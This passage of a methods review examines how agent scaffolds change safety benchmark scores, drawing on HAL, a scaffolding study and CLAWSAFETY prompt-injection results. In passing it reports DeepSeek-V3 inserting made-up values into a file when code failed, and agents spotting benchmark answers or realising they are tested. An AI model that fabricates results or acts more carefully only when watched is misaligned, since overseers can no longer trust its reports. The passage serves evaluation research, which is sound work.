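Conferences may favour attacks with a clear measure of success. In the survey of 40 benchmarks, 60% of those on prompt injection had passed peer review, compared with 17% of those on autonomy. But the autonomy figure is one benchmark out of six, and all six were recent, so some may still have been under review. Surveys can also reflect conferences' preferences. For work published up to 2024, the survey that sorted papers by timescale accepted any relevant paper from a leading conference but required at least 20 citations for most others.

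OpenClaw did not end the pressure to produce comparable numbers. Wei and colleagues describe the live-lab study as qualitative and present their own benchmark as its quantitative complement. To get those numbers, they went back to fresh machines, fixed scripts and short conversations, although their scaffold could have run for weeks.

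## Separating the scaffold's effect from the model's

Every score in an agent safety test comes from one model running in one scaffold. The scaffold's influence on that score can be part of the result or a source of error, depending on what the researcher wants to learn. A company about to release a coding assistant needs to know how its model and scaffold behave together, and how much each contributes matters less. A researcher testing whether a new training method made a model more careful needs a result about the model, which should still hold when another group uses different software. Runs that give the company strong evidence about the combination can give the researcher only weak evidence about the model.

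### Main effects and interactions

The standard way to separate the scaffold's effect from the model's is to run every model in every scaffold on the same tasks, which is called a crossed design. The attack success rates below are invented.

| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 30% | +10 points |
| Model B | 40% | 50% | +10 points |
| Model C | 35% | 15% | −20 points |

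With only Models A and B, the study would have found a pure main effect, because the second scaffold makes both models more vulnerable by the same amount. That increase matters to anyone who uses the agents, but it can't change which model looks safer. Including Model C produces an interaction, meaning the scaffold's effect depends on the model. Model A is the safest in one scaffold and Model C in the other, so a ranking from either scaffold alone would be misleading. Some interactions are milder and change the gaps between models but not their order.

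The average attack success rate across the three models is 31.7% with either scaffold, even though changing the scaffold shifted every model's rate by at least 10 percentage points. A paper that reported only the averages would suggest that the scaffold made no difference.

Incomplete designs can't separate these effects. Running one model in two scaffolds shows whether the scaffold matters for that model, but not whether other models would respond the same way. Running each model in its own scaffold shows even less, because any difference could come from the model or the scaffold. RedCode's comparison of OpenCodeInterpreter with ReAct had this problem.

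### More tasks or more scaffolds?

A group with a fixed budget has to decide whether to spend it on more tasks or more scaffolds. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, approach this with generalizability theory, a statistical method that divides the variation in scores among its sources. For a ranking of models based on *n*ᵢ tasks and *n*ₐ scaffolds, they define reliability as

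σ²(M) / [σ²(M) + σ²(IM)/*n*ᵢ + σ²(MA)/*n*ₐ + σ²(res)/(*n*ᵢ × *n*ₐ)].

Here σ²(M) is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds, which is what the researcher wants to measure. The other terms can distort the ranking. σ²(IM) reflects different models being good at different tasks, σ²(MA) is the interaction between model and scaffold, and σ²(res) covers luck and anything specific to one combination of model, task and scaffold. Reliability ranges from 0, when none of the measured differences between models persist across tasks and scaffolds, to 1, when all of them do. The formula omits the scaffold's main effect because it shifts every model's score equally and so doesn't change the ranking.

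Each task ends in either success or failure, so Hardy and colleagues measure these variances in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. On that scale, the residual variance is fixed at π²/3, or about 3.29.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that σ²(M) and σ²(IM) are both 1, σ²(MA) is 0.5 and σ²(res) is 3.29. With 100 tasks and one scaffold, the reliability is 1 / (1 + 0.01 + 0.5 + 0.033), or 0.65. The table gives the reliability for other designs.

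| Tasks | Scaffolds | Runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.65 |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 0.66 |
| Unlimited | 1 | Unlimited | 0.67 |
| 33 | 3 | 99 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 0.84 |

Adding tasks barely helps here, because it does not reduce the 0.5 that comes from using a single scaffold. Dividing about 100 runs among three scaffolds works much better than giving one scaffold 300 runs. If the interaction were only 0.05, however, 100 tasks in one scaffold would already give a reliability of 0.92, so the best design depends on the size of the interaction, which researchers rarely know in advance.

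The formula leaves out the work of setting up each scaffold, which can cost a small group more than the runs. It also treats the scaffolds as a random sample from those the researcher cares about. It would count three near-copies of ReAct as three scaffolds, though they would provide much less information than three distinct ones.

When a researcher ranks model–scaffold pairs, the scaffold's main effect and its interaction with the model are both part of what the researcher wants to measure. Suppose that, in the example, the scaffold's main effect has a variance of 0.5 and the interaction between task and scaffold has a variance of 1. With 100 tasks, the reliability is then 0.97 for the pair ranking and 0.65 for the model ranking.

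### Browser-Use against SeeAct

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) describes HAL, an evaluation harness from Princeton that lets researchers compare several scaffolds on one benchmark without rewriting the benchmark's code. A scaffold only has to provide one Python function that takes a task and returns an answer. HAL then runs the task on an isolated machine, logs the model calls, tracks the cost and scores the answer.

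The first release covered 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks and cost about $40,000. The benchmarks measure how well agents do their tasks, not how safe they are, and newer models have replaced the ones tested. The results are still useful for seeing how much changing the scaffold can alter a ranking.

One of the benchmarks, Online Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on live websites. HAL tested ten model settings in both Browser-Use, which controls the browser through an automation library, and SeeAct, which works from screenshots.

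| Model | SeeAct | Browser-Use | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 42.3% | 32.0% | +10.3 |
| o3, medium reasoning | 39.0% | 29.0% | +10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7% | 40.0% | −3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, high reasoning | 36.7% | 39.3% | −2.6 |
| o4-mini, high reasoning | 32.0% | 20.0% | +12.0 |
| o4-mini, low reasoning | 31.7% | 18.3% | +13.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high reasoning | 30.3% | 39.3% | −9.0 |
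| GPT-4.1 | 30.3% | 36.3% | −6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.3% | 38.3% | −10.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26.7% | 29.0% | −2.3 |
| Average | 33.4% | 32.2% | +1.3 |

The scaffold's main effect is about one point, but its interaction with the model is large. GPT-5 ranked first with SeeAct and sixth with Browser-Use, and the correlation between the two rankings is close to zero. HAL ran most combinations only once, so some of the smaller differences are probably noise. But noise can't explain the whole pattern, because the standard deviation of the differences in the table is about 9 points, while the standard error of a difference between two of these scores is at most about 4.

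Kapoor and colleagues conclude that Claude models do better in Browser-Use and OpenAI's models in SeeAct. But GPT-4.1 scored 6 points higher in Browser-Use than in SeeAct.

They also cite a ninefold difference in cost as an effect of the scaffold, but that figure compares GPT-5 in SeeAct ($171) with Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use ($1,577), so the model changed too. The scaffold still has a big effect on cost when the model is held fixed. Browser-Use cost 6.4 times as much as SeeAct with Sonnet 4 and 4.3 times as much with GPT-5.

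A large main effect and a large interaction can also occur together. HAL ran 13 model settings on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks in both SWE-agent and its own general-purpose scaffold. On average, the models solved 42.3% of the tasks in SWE-agent and 16.3% in the general scaffold. o4-mini with low reasoning and Claude Opus 4.1 both scored 54% in SWE-agent, so a group using only that scaffold would have judged them equally capable. In the general scaffold, they scored 6% and 42% respectively. OpenAI's o3 scored 46% in SWE-agent and 0% in the general scaffold, which looks more like a fault in how the model and scaffold worked together than a lack of skill, though confirming this would require checking the logs.

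### How well scaffolds agree on HAL

Hardy and colleagues applied their method to a later, larger set of HAL results, with 29,923 runs, 13 scaffolds and 54 models, counting each reasoning setting as a separate model. The table gives the reliability of the model ranking as tested, the reliability that ranking could reach with unlimited tasks of the same kind, and the reliability of the ranking of model–scaffold pairs.

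| Benchmark | Models | Models, unlimited tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| SciCode | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| USACO | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.99 |
| GAIA | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| AssistantBench | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| Online Mind2Web | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.97 |

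HAL ranks model-scaffold pairs very reliably on every benchmark, but it ranks models well on only two. Even adding unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.10.

Hardy and colleagues also estimate how closely the model rankings from two scaffolds would agree if both scaffolds ran the same tasks. Agreement ranges from 0.15 on Online Mind2Web (95% interval 0.004 to 0.58) to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard (0.63 to 0.95), where 1 is perfect agreement. These intervals are wide but do not overlap, which is fairly good evidence that agreement differs between benchmarks. The order of the benchmarks in between is uncertain.

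The results are imprecise mainly because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. USACO, a set of programming contest problems, had 14 model–scaffold pairs for 13 models. Only one model ran in both scaffolds, so the USACO result must depend heavily on the statistical assumptions. The TAU-bench data include a scaffold that HAL had dropped because its prompt contained examples from the test.

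Even an excellent benchmark can have low reliability if the models are all about equally capable, because σ²(M) is then small and the models are hard to rank. The same benchmark could be much more reliable for a more varied group of models.

Scaffolds can also change which tasks an agent solves without changing its total score. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that success on individual tasks varies more between scaffolds than between models. This fits the CyberGym result, where four scaffolds had similar success rates but solved different tasks. In a safety test, two scaffolds could have the same attack success rate and still be vulnerable to different attacks.

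### 60,112 safety evaluations

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, provides a large crossed design on safety. Six models from February 2026 answered questions from four benchmarks, which test for social bias, false beliefs, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and poor judgement about when to refuse. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds that Gringras wrote for the study:

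- a ReAct loop with a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad;
- a multi-agent scaffold in which a critic reviews the first answer, which the model may then revise;
- a map-reduce scaffold, which splits a question into parts, has the model answer each part separately and then combines the answers.

Gringras preregistered the main hypotheses and a rule that effects within 2 percentage points would count as practically equivalent to no effect. After exclusions, the analysis covered 60,112 answers. The ReAct and multi-agent scaffolds each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 points on average, which is within that margin. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, or about one more unsafe answer in every 14.

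The type of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variance in outcomes, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. But a share of variance is a poor guide to the size of an effect, because most of the variance comes from differences between individual questions and answers. Suppose that 75% of all answers were safe. The variance of a single safe-or-unsafe outcome would then be 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.1875. The average effects of the four setups (0, −0.8, −0.8 and −7.3 points) have a variance of about 0.0009, which is 0.5% of that. So the type of scaffold can explain only 0.5% of the variance even when one scaffold makes one answer in 14 unsafe.

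The benchmark's 15.1% also matters less than its size suggests, because it mostly reflects differences in difficulty between benchmarks, which cancel out when researchers compare models on the same benchmark.

Averaging obscures large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce reduced Claude Opus 4.6's share of non-sycophantic answers by 16.8 points and increased Llama 4 Maverick's by 18.8 points. With 500 questions per setup, the standard error of each change is about 3 points, so these changes are very unlikely to be due to chance. Gringras chose to highlight these results, so they aren't necessarily typical.

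### Why map-reduce changed the answers

Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split a question. The model therefore answered the parts as open questions, and the options returned only in the last step, which combined the answers. In a smaller follow-up experiment, switching the same questions from multiple-choice to open-ended raised measured safety by 4.8 points for bias and 19.6 points for sycophancy. The two formats also needed different scoring methods, so these figures do not isolate a change in the models' behaviour.

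The follow-up also tested a scaffold that gave the whole question to three workers and combined their answers. On multiple-choice questions, the number of safe answers was the same with and without this scaffold, at 772 of 1,100. Dividing the work among several calls therefore did little harm in itself, which supports the view that the missing information was responsible.

But the missing options don't fully explain the sycophancy results. Open-ended questions made models look less sycophantic on average, and Opus 4.6 had the best score in that format, yet map-reduce made Opus more sycophantic. Another part of the scaffold, such as the instructions for splitting up the question, may have affected Opus more than Llama. Gringras notes that the design can't separate a scaffold's structure from its internal prompts.

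The near-zero result for ReAct may have a simpler explanation. Gringras's version called the model again only if it used a tool, and just 24% of the ReAct runs with available records included a tool call. In the other runs, the scaffold added instructions to the prompt but did not loop. The result is good evidence that the extra instructions had little effect on these scores, but much weaker evidence about a coding agent that reads files and runs commands for 50 turns.

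### One model in three scaffolds

*CLAWSAFETY* tests what agents do rather than what they answer. Wei and colleagues measured how often prompt injections in skill files, emails or web pages succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three scaffolds, OpenClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. Nanobot is a lightweight scaffold from the University of Hong Kong, and NemoClaw is NVIDIA's version of OpenClaw with controls on network and file access.

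| Scaffold | Skill files | Email | Web pages | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 55.0% | 45.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| NemoClaw | 58.3% | 58.3% | 20.8% | 45.8% |
| Nanobot | 50.0% | 62.5% | 33.3% | 48.6% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that the choice of scaffold alone shifted the attack success rate by 8.6 points. *CLAWSAFETY* has 120 cases. If the OpenClaw and Nanobot rates came from 120 separate cases each, the standard error of the gap would be

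√(0.400 × 0.600/120 + 0.486 × 0.514/120) = 0.064,

or 6.4 points. The 95% confidence interval would run from about −4 to +21 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

The scaffolds presumably ran the same cases, so a paired analysis, which would use only the cases where their outcomes differed, could be more precise. If 14 attacks worked only in Nanobot and 4 only in OpenClaw, the gap would be about 8 points with a standard error of 3.5, which is fairly convincing. If the numbers were 35 and 25, which is also consistent with the published rates, the gap would be the same but the standard error would be 6.4 points.

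The Nanobot figures are not compatible with 120 cases. The benchmark has 40 cases for each type of attack, and one of the figures is 33.3%, which no whole number of cases out of 40 gives. The Nanobot figures do fit 24 cases of each type, with 12, 15 and 8 successes (35 out of 72 in total), and the NemoClaw figures also fit 24 of each type. Yet the paper reports 2,520 runs, which is exactly the number needed to run 120 cases three times each in all seven model–scaffold pairs.

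If Nanobot ran only 72 cases, the standard error without pairing rises to 7.4 points. A more serious problem is that Wei and colleagues may have tested Nanobot in only three of the five professional fields, since each type of attack has eight cases per field and 24 cases of each type could cover just three. Attacks succeeded almost twice as often in the easiest field, software operations, as in the hardest, legal work. The gap between OpenClaw and Nanobot could therefore come partly or entirely from the mix of fields.

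The claim that Nanobot reverses the order of the attacks is weaker still. Email attacks succeeded more often than skill-file attacks on Nanobot, but the difference was three cases, with 24 cases of each type.

Even if the gap is real, this study can't show whether Nanobot makes every model more vulnerable (a main effect) or only Claude (an interaction), because only Sonnet 4.6 ran in all three scaffolds. The evidence that models differ is much stronger. In OpenClaw, the attack success rate ranged from 40.0% for Sonnet 4.6 to 75.0% for GPT-5.1, a difference of 35 percentage points and about four times the gap between scaffolds.

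### Can small averages and large interactions both be right?

The results from HAL and Gringras are compatible, although they seem to support opposite conclusions about scaffolds. In the combined HAL data, scaffolds explained about 2% of the variance on average, and models explained about 3%. A share as small as that 2%, or the 0.5% in Gringras, doesn't by itself show that scaffolds are negligible, because by that standard the choice of model would hardly matter either.

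It is better to compare the interaction between models and scaffolds with the differences between models, which researchers are trying to measure. In the HAL data, the interaction accounts for about 2.3% of the variance and differences between models account for about 5.3%, with both figures including effects specific to one benchmark. The interaction is therefore more than two-fifths as large as the differences between models, though both are small next to the differences between tasks.

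The studies also measure different outcomes with different kinds of scaffold. HAL compares complete agents, and one that can't operate a website will fail most tasks whichever model it uses. Gringras compares short chains of prompts on questions that need no tools, so the scaffold has fewer ways to interfere. *CLAWSAFETY* compares complete agents under attack, where the way a scaffold labels an email or loads a skill file can affect the outcome. A near-zero effect in Gringras's study is therefore no reason to expect one in *CLAWSAFETY*, nor does a large interaction in HAL prove that safety scores behave the same way.

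Among these studies, Gringras's sycophancy result is the best evidence for a large interaction on a safety measure, but it comes from a scaffold that removed part of the question. The SusVibes study of insecure code also suggests an interaction. Of the four models, Kimi K2 wrote the fewest secure features in SWE-agent and the most in Claude Code, though its lead in Claude Code was only about four tasks. The reversal between AutoGen and MetaGPT on file and web attacks is related, if its labels are correct, but there the scaffold's effect depended on the type of attack rather than the model.

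A safety score from one scaffold is therefore best treated as a result about the model and scaffold together. A claim about the model alone needs at least a second scaffold, preferably one that differs in a way that could affect the score, such as how it presents untrusted text.

### Planning a crossed safety test

Crossed tests need more cases than most safety benchmarks have. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between attack success rates of 40% and 48.6%, a study would need about 520 separate cases per scaffold. Detecting an interaction of the same size between two models and two scaffolds would take about twice as many cases in each of the four combinations, because an interaction is a difference between two differences. Running the same cases in every combination can reduce these numbers considerably. A small research group might reasonably look only for large interactions,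 like the ones on Online Mind2Web.

The environment has to stay the same across scaffolds, since small details can have large effects. In one *CLAWSAFETY* experiment on eight cases, Wei et al. replaced the names of the user's colleagues with job titles. Sonnet 4.6 leaked all 40 planted secrets when it saw names but only 19 when it saw job titles. The model and scaffold were the same, so changing such details along with the scaffold could easily lead researchers to attribute the effect to the wrong one.

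Researchers should also report exposure for every combination of model and scaffold. Otherwise, an interaction between model and scaffold that affects skill may be mistaken for one that affects safety.

Testing on different kinds of tasks helps support a general claim about models. Hardy and colleagues project that a ranking based on one HAL benchmark would have a reliability of about 0.44 across agent tasks in general, compared with 0.75 if the same number of tasks came from all nine HAL benchmarks. They also estimate that about 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set. These savings apply to measuring task performance, and a safety test that looks for rare failures would need more cases.

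The adjusted ranking, which tries to remove the influence of scaffolds and tasks, also matched the rankings on four outside benchmarks better than simple average scores did, with an average rank correlation of 0.79 against 0.46. But three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models, and the improvement was not statistically conclusive on any single benchmark.

Finally, researchers should publish the outcome of every case for every model–scaffold pair. Readers could then check whether each scaffold ran the same cases and do the paired comparison that the *CLAWSAFETY* percentages don't allow.

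## Finding errors that the scaffold introduces

A scaffold can distort a safety score through ordinary faults, such as a crash that ends the run early or a prompt that contains the answers, and these faults are not visible in the final score. Researchers can find many of them by running harmless versions of the tasks, reading some trajectories and using a model to search the rest. They also need to keep every component at a fixed version and repeat the checks whenever they change a component.

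### Run harmless versions of the tasks

A harmless version of a task keeps everything except the dangerous part. If the real test hides an instruction in an email, the harmless version puts an ordinary sentence in the same place. The agent should complete this version, and the scorer should report no harm. If the agent fails, the scaffold or environment may be broken, and a "safe" result on the real test is weak evidence that the agent is safe. If the scorer reports harm, the result is a false positive.

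Broken environments are common. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search HAL's logs for barriers the agent could not get past, such as a crashed browser or a missing software package.

| Benchmark | Failed runs with a barrier | Successful runs with a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 56.4% | 2.3% |
| SciCode | 43.8% | 28.0% |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 40.3% | 10.6% |

These figures are rough. On AssistantBench, the model was told to flag only runs that ended without a final answer. Such runs are very unlikely to succeed, so the instruction accounts for part of the difference between the columns. On SciCode, barriers were also common in successful runs, so they cannot explain every failure. The published human checks of the search cover only other labels.

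In most safety tests, a barrier makes the agent look safer than it is, because a run that fails before exposure cannot cause the harm being tested. Rate limits can have the same effect. Kapoor and colleagues found that when a provider rejects a call and the scaffold neither retries nor reports the error, the evaluation harness records a wrong answer. In a safety test, a script that checks whether the agent deleted a file would record the same failure as a safe run.

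A barrier can also make an agent look worse. CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce published research by running its code. When DeepSeek-V3 could not get a script to work, it inserted made-up values into the file. A test of honesty should count that as a failure, but the failure rate would depend partly on how often the scripts break.

After repairing a fault, researchers should rerun both the harmless and the harmful versions. Discarding crashed runs from only one set would leave the two sets with different tasks.

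### Read some trajectories

The next step is to read a random sample of trajectories from each model–scaffold pair, including runs scored as safe. Whoever reads them needs the complete prompt, because some faults come from how the scaffold's instructions interact with the benchmark's.

AssistantBench requires the agent to return an empty answer if it cannot find the information. The scaffold that HAL used required it to write an answer anyway and mark the run as unsuccessful. Claude Opus 4 followed the scaffold's instructions and explained what was missing, and the benchmark treated the explanation as its answer. A safety test that counts any non-empty answer as compliance would similarly misclassify a refusal, making the agent look less safe than it is.

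An instruction can also add caution that does not come from the model. The AssistantBench prompt includes an instruction not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld an answer even though it had found the right information. A similar instruction in a safety benchmark would make the model look more careful than it would be without that instruction.

The worked examples in the prompt need checking too. HAL's first scaffold for TAU-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, came from the benchmark's official repository and loaded its examples from a file. Kapoor and colleagues had spent about $1,000 on runs before they searched the logs and found that the file contained tasks from the test. They excluded the scaffold from their benchmark results.

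They conclude that automated log analysis is essential because accuracy scores alone would never have revealed the leak. They are right about the scores, but comparing the text of the example file with the test tasks would probably have caught the leak before the first run, with almost no effort.

The direction of the bias depends on what the leaked examples show. If they show an agent correctly refusing a refund, the tested agent can copy the refusal and will look too safe. If they show an agent completing harmful requests, the tested agent will probably look less safe. Examples that only help with navigation would let more runs reach the point of exposure, which could raise the rate of harm over all runs.

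HAL's best-known examples of costly mistakes come from this scaffold. In one, Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. The example still holds despite the leak, because seeing test tasks should have made such errors rarer. But the leak makes these runs unreliable for estimating how often agents make them.

### Search the rest with a model

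HAL's full log analysis covered 2,184 transcripts, too many to read closely. Kapoor and colleagues used Docent, a tool that has a language model answer a question about each transcript. They started with simple questions and refined them into decision trees, with GPT-5 as the judge. One question was whether the agent had tried the same failed click at least twice in a row without changing its approach.

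People then checked some of the flagged runs. The model was correct on 87% of 49 AssistantBench runs flagged for breaking an instruction, and on 94% of 36 such runs on TAU-bench. These checks measure false alarms but not missed cases, which are harder to find in long transcripts.

A group can estimate an upper limit on the number of faulty runs its search missed by reading some of the unflagged runs. Suppose the search leaves 900 runs unflagged, and a person reads 60 of them at random and finds no faults. The 95% upper limit on the fault rate among unflagged runs is then about 3/60, or 5%, so the search could still have missed around 45 faulty runs.

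It also makes sense to search successful runs for comparison. On SciCode, the model found a tool error in 97.7% of failed runs but also in every successful run, so the presence of a tool error does not by itself explain why a run failed.

The search also found eight cases in which an AssistantBench agent came across the correct answer online, either in a copy of the benchmark on the website Hugging Face or in a research paper. The agents did not necessarily use these answers. In one published example, GPT-4.1 saw the answer in a paper's summary but decided to solve the task itself. In another, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recognised that it had found a dataset for testing AI agents.

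When an agent finds a benchmark's answers or learns that it is being tested, the effect on its safety score depends on the test. A copied solution makes the model look more dangerous in a hacking test, while a copied fix makes it look safer in a test of secure coding, as Endor Labs found with agents that searched a project's history. In a test of harmful behaviour, an agent that realises it is being tested may behave more carefully than usual. Blocking the benchmark's pages helps in all three cases, though agents may recognise a test in other ways.

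### Software that changes between runs

mini-SWE-agent shows how much can change under one name. Version 1 finds the model's command by parsing its text, while version 2 has the model make a tool call, a structured request that the provider's interface supports directly. According to the SWE-bench team, the temperature setting changed as well. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. The team set it to 0 in version 1 where the model allowed this, and leaves it unset in version 2.

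Either change could affect a safety result. Models may refuse less often when a request comes with tool definitions, as earlier experiments found. More randomness makes repeated runs differ more, so an attacker who gets five tries may be more likely to succeed at least once. Nobody can predict the net effect from the version numbers, so a difference between a version 1 study and a version 2 study is weak evidence about the models.

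Even when a scaffold change doesn't affect an agent's abilities, it can change which files the agent opens and therefore which planted attacks it encounters. *The Devil Is in the Interface* compared six ways of presenting similar tools to coding agents, over 11,700 trajectories. Compared with bash alone, adding natural-language search increased agents' access to relevant files by more than 11%, and agents using an interface based on Python code needed 41.6% fewer steps for similar performance.

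Researchers can keep the scaffold at one version, but they usually don't control the computers that run the model. Kapoor and colleagues report that Together AI, which hosts open models, began serving a new version of DeepSeek R1 under the old name on the day it came out. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to several hosts, could by default send one call to a copy of a model stored in 4-bit numbers and the next to a copy stored in 8-bit numbers. Lower precision saves memory but can change the output.

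These silent changes are more dangerous than ones that cause an error. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini without an option that many scaffolds relied on, the scaffolds broke and their developers had to fix them. If a host swaps the model, however, the runs continue, and a group that tests one scaffold in the first week and another in the second could mistake the effect of the swap for a difference between the scaffolds. Alternating between the scaffolds throughout the study spreads any such change across both.

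Running the same tasks at the start and end of the study can reveal large changes in the success rate. With 50 tasks and a success rate near 50%, the standard error of the difference between the two rounds is about 10 percentage points if the rounds are independent, so this check would miss a small change.

Repeating every check after every update is unrealistic for some projects. AG2, a multi-agent library descended from AutoGen, had 18 releases between July 27 and November 22, 2026 (Wang and Wu, 2026, *ag2 1.3.4*). It is more practical to keep one version for the whole study unless an update is necessary, and to rerun the harmless tasks and a sample of the harmful ones after any update.

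### Who maintains the scaffolds in late 2026

The shared scaffolds have changed hands or direction since the first safety studies used them. AutoGen's history is the most confusing. Microsoft announced in *Clearing Up AutoGen Fork Confusion* (November 2024) that it had lost administrator access to the AutoGen package `pyautogen`, and that the current version had no connection with its project. Chi Wang and Qingyun Wu, two of AutoGen's original authors, lead AG2, a separate continuation of AutoGen. A script that installed `pyautogen` without specifying a version could therefore have switched to another group's software without the researcher editing it.

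The name `ag2` has also changed its meaning. It was once another name for `pyautogen`, as AG2's *Alias package for pyautogen* shows. Since version 1.0, released in July 2026, it has installed a redesigned library without the old agent classes or group chat, so old code that gets this library will stop with an error. Wang and Wu direct users with older code to the package `ag2-classic`, but AG2's *Release History* calls the package `autogen`.

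Microsoft has moved its own development from AutoGen to a successor, Microsoft Agent Framework. VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern* reported that Microsoft promised to keep releasing bug fixes and security patches for AutoGen. By August 2026, the community managed AutoGen, with limited support and no new features planned.

OpenHands has become the product of a well-funded company. OpenHands' *In the news* lists investments of $5 million in 2024 and $18.8 million in 2025, followed in May 2026 by a product for managing agents across an organisation. The page for Brennan's talk *Sandboxes Aren't Optional* lists Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon as the company's chief scientist. Brennan points out in *OpenHands Joins the Open Secure AI Alliance to Help Build AI Security* that the agent's code still has the MIT licence. Researchers can therefore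 keep and modify old copies whatever the company does next. Investment pays for maintenance that a university group might struggle to provide, but customers' needs may influence the defaults that researchers inherit.

SWE-agent's developers have replaced it with mini-SWE-agent. They keep version 1 of the newer scaffold on a separate branch. Version 2.3.0 was released in May 2026 (Lieret and Jimenez, 2026, *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*).

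| Software in the old study | Status in late 2026 | Where to start when repeating the study |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | No longer its team's default | The original SWE-agent release |
| mini-SWE-agent 1.x | Replaced by 2.x | The matching version tag or the version 1 branch |
| OpenHands V0 | Replaced by V1, whose SDK has its own repository | The original release and container image |
| Microsoft's AutoGen | Maintenance only, run by the community | Microsoft's packages, at the original version |
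| AG2 before 1.0 | Critical and security fixes only | The classic package, after checking its name and version |

### Repeating an old study

The old code is often easier to recover than the old model. AG2 has removed example notebooks that relied on unavailable or outdated models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose model family was used in several early multi-agent attacks. Studies of open models are easier to repeat because anyone who saved the weights can still run the models.

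If the old model is available, the first step is to run it in the old scaffold on some of the original tasks and compare the result with the published one. The researcher can then run the new model in the old scaffold, and finally move the new model to the new scaffold.

If the old model is no longer available, the first comparison is impossible. When an attack that worked in 2024 fails against a new model, the new model may be better trained, or the rebuilt environment may never deliver the attack. The harmless tasks and a log of whether the model saw the attack can help rule out the second explanation. Old software also has unpatched security holes, so it should run in an isolated container even if the original study did not use one.

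Microsoft built Magentic-One on its own version of AutoGen, so a group that wants to repeat the control-flow hijacking attacks on Magentic-One should start with that version rather than AG2.

### What a paper should report

OpenAI published scores for its open model gpt-oss-20b with tools, but disclosed neither the tools nor the scaffold. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) reconstructed both. Mavrin prompted the model without tool definitions, observed which tools it still tried to call, and built a scaffold that used the model's native message format. With this scaffold, the model solved 60.4% of SWE-bench Verified at the high reasoning setting, compared with the published 60.7%. Although the totals are similar, the model may solve different tasks with the two scaffolds.

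To let others rerun a safety study, a paper should give:

1. **The scaffold:** its repository, exact package name, version and commit (the identifier of one saved state of the code), along with any local changes.
2. **Everything the model receives:** system prompts, worked examples and tool definitions, as well as how the scaffold extracts actions and shortens the history.
3. **The model:** its full identifier, the host and the dates of the runs. For open models, this includes the weights and numerical precision.
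4. **Model settings:** temperature and reasoning effort, with the token budget if known. LiteLLM, the software HAL used to call models, set "high" to 4,096 tokens for Anthropic's models, while OpenAI does not disclose its budgets.
5. **The environment:** a saved container image, the starting files and accounts, network access, and any safety layers or automatic approvals.
6. **Limits and errors:** the maximum steps, time and cost, and what the scaffold does after an invalid reply, a refusal or a rate limit.
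7. **The scoring:** the scripts, the judge's model and prompt, and the results of human checks on both flagged and unflagged runs.
8. **Every run:** its task, outcome and exposure, including the harmless runs, repeats and exclusions, with a reason for each exclusion.
9. **The trajectories:** complete logs with real secrets and working attacks removed. A password-protected archive makes it less likely that future agents will find the answers online.

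## Judging whether a result holds for agents in use

People who use coding agents at work mostly run products such as Claude Code, Codex or Cursor. A result from a research scaffold may apply to one of these products if the product gives the model similar tools, lets the same attack reach the model and has no defence that would stop the harm.

### What products add to the loop

Barbaste and colleagues examined about four million lines of source code from eleven agents. None of the agents' runtimes imports a general-purpose agent framework such as AutoGen or LangGraph, and Gemini CLI does not use Google's own framework. An attack success rate measured in AutoGen therefore comes from software that none of these agents runs.

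The weakness behind the attack could still exist in agents in use. In Claude Code's coordinator mode, a lead agent plans the next phase from its workers' reports, much like the AutoGen orchestrators that accepted false status reports. Only a test on Claude Code could show whether it makes the same mistake. The study concentrates on coding agents, so it doesn't show how many companies use AutoGen in their own systems.

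The agents' defences vary widely. The table describes versions from July 2026, except for Claude Code, where the source dates from March and the current product may differ.

| Agent | Tools | What can stop an action | Operating-system sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 1 | Step, cost and time limits | Optional container |
| Pi | 7 | Nothing by default | None, by design |
| OpenCode | 17 | Rules that allow most actions inside the project | None |
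| Codex | 25–30 | Policy rules, hooks and a model that reviews approvals | Built in |
| Gemini CLI | 35+ | Four approval modes, from read-only to approving everything | Built in |
| Claude Code | 43 | Rules, a model that classifies actions, and user approval | Optional |
| OpenClaw | 109+ | Access scopes and approval for some actions | None |

Codex has the most layers. Its policy rules allow a command, forbid it or require approval. Hooks, which are external programs that run at set points, can also block an action. When a command needs approval, a separate model session reviews it, and Codex rejects the command if the review times out or returns an unreadable verdict. The sandbox restricts which files the command can change and can cut off network access.

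### Errors in both directions

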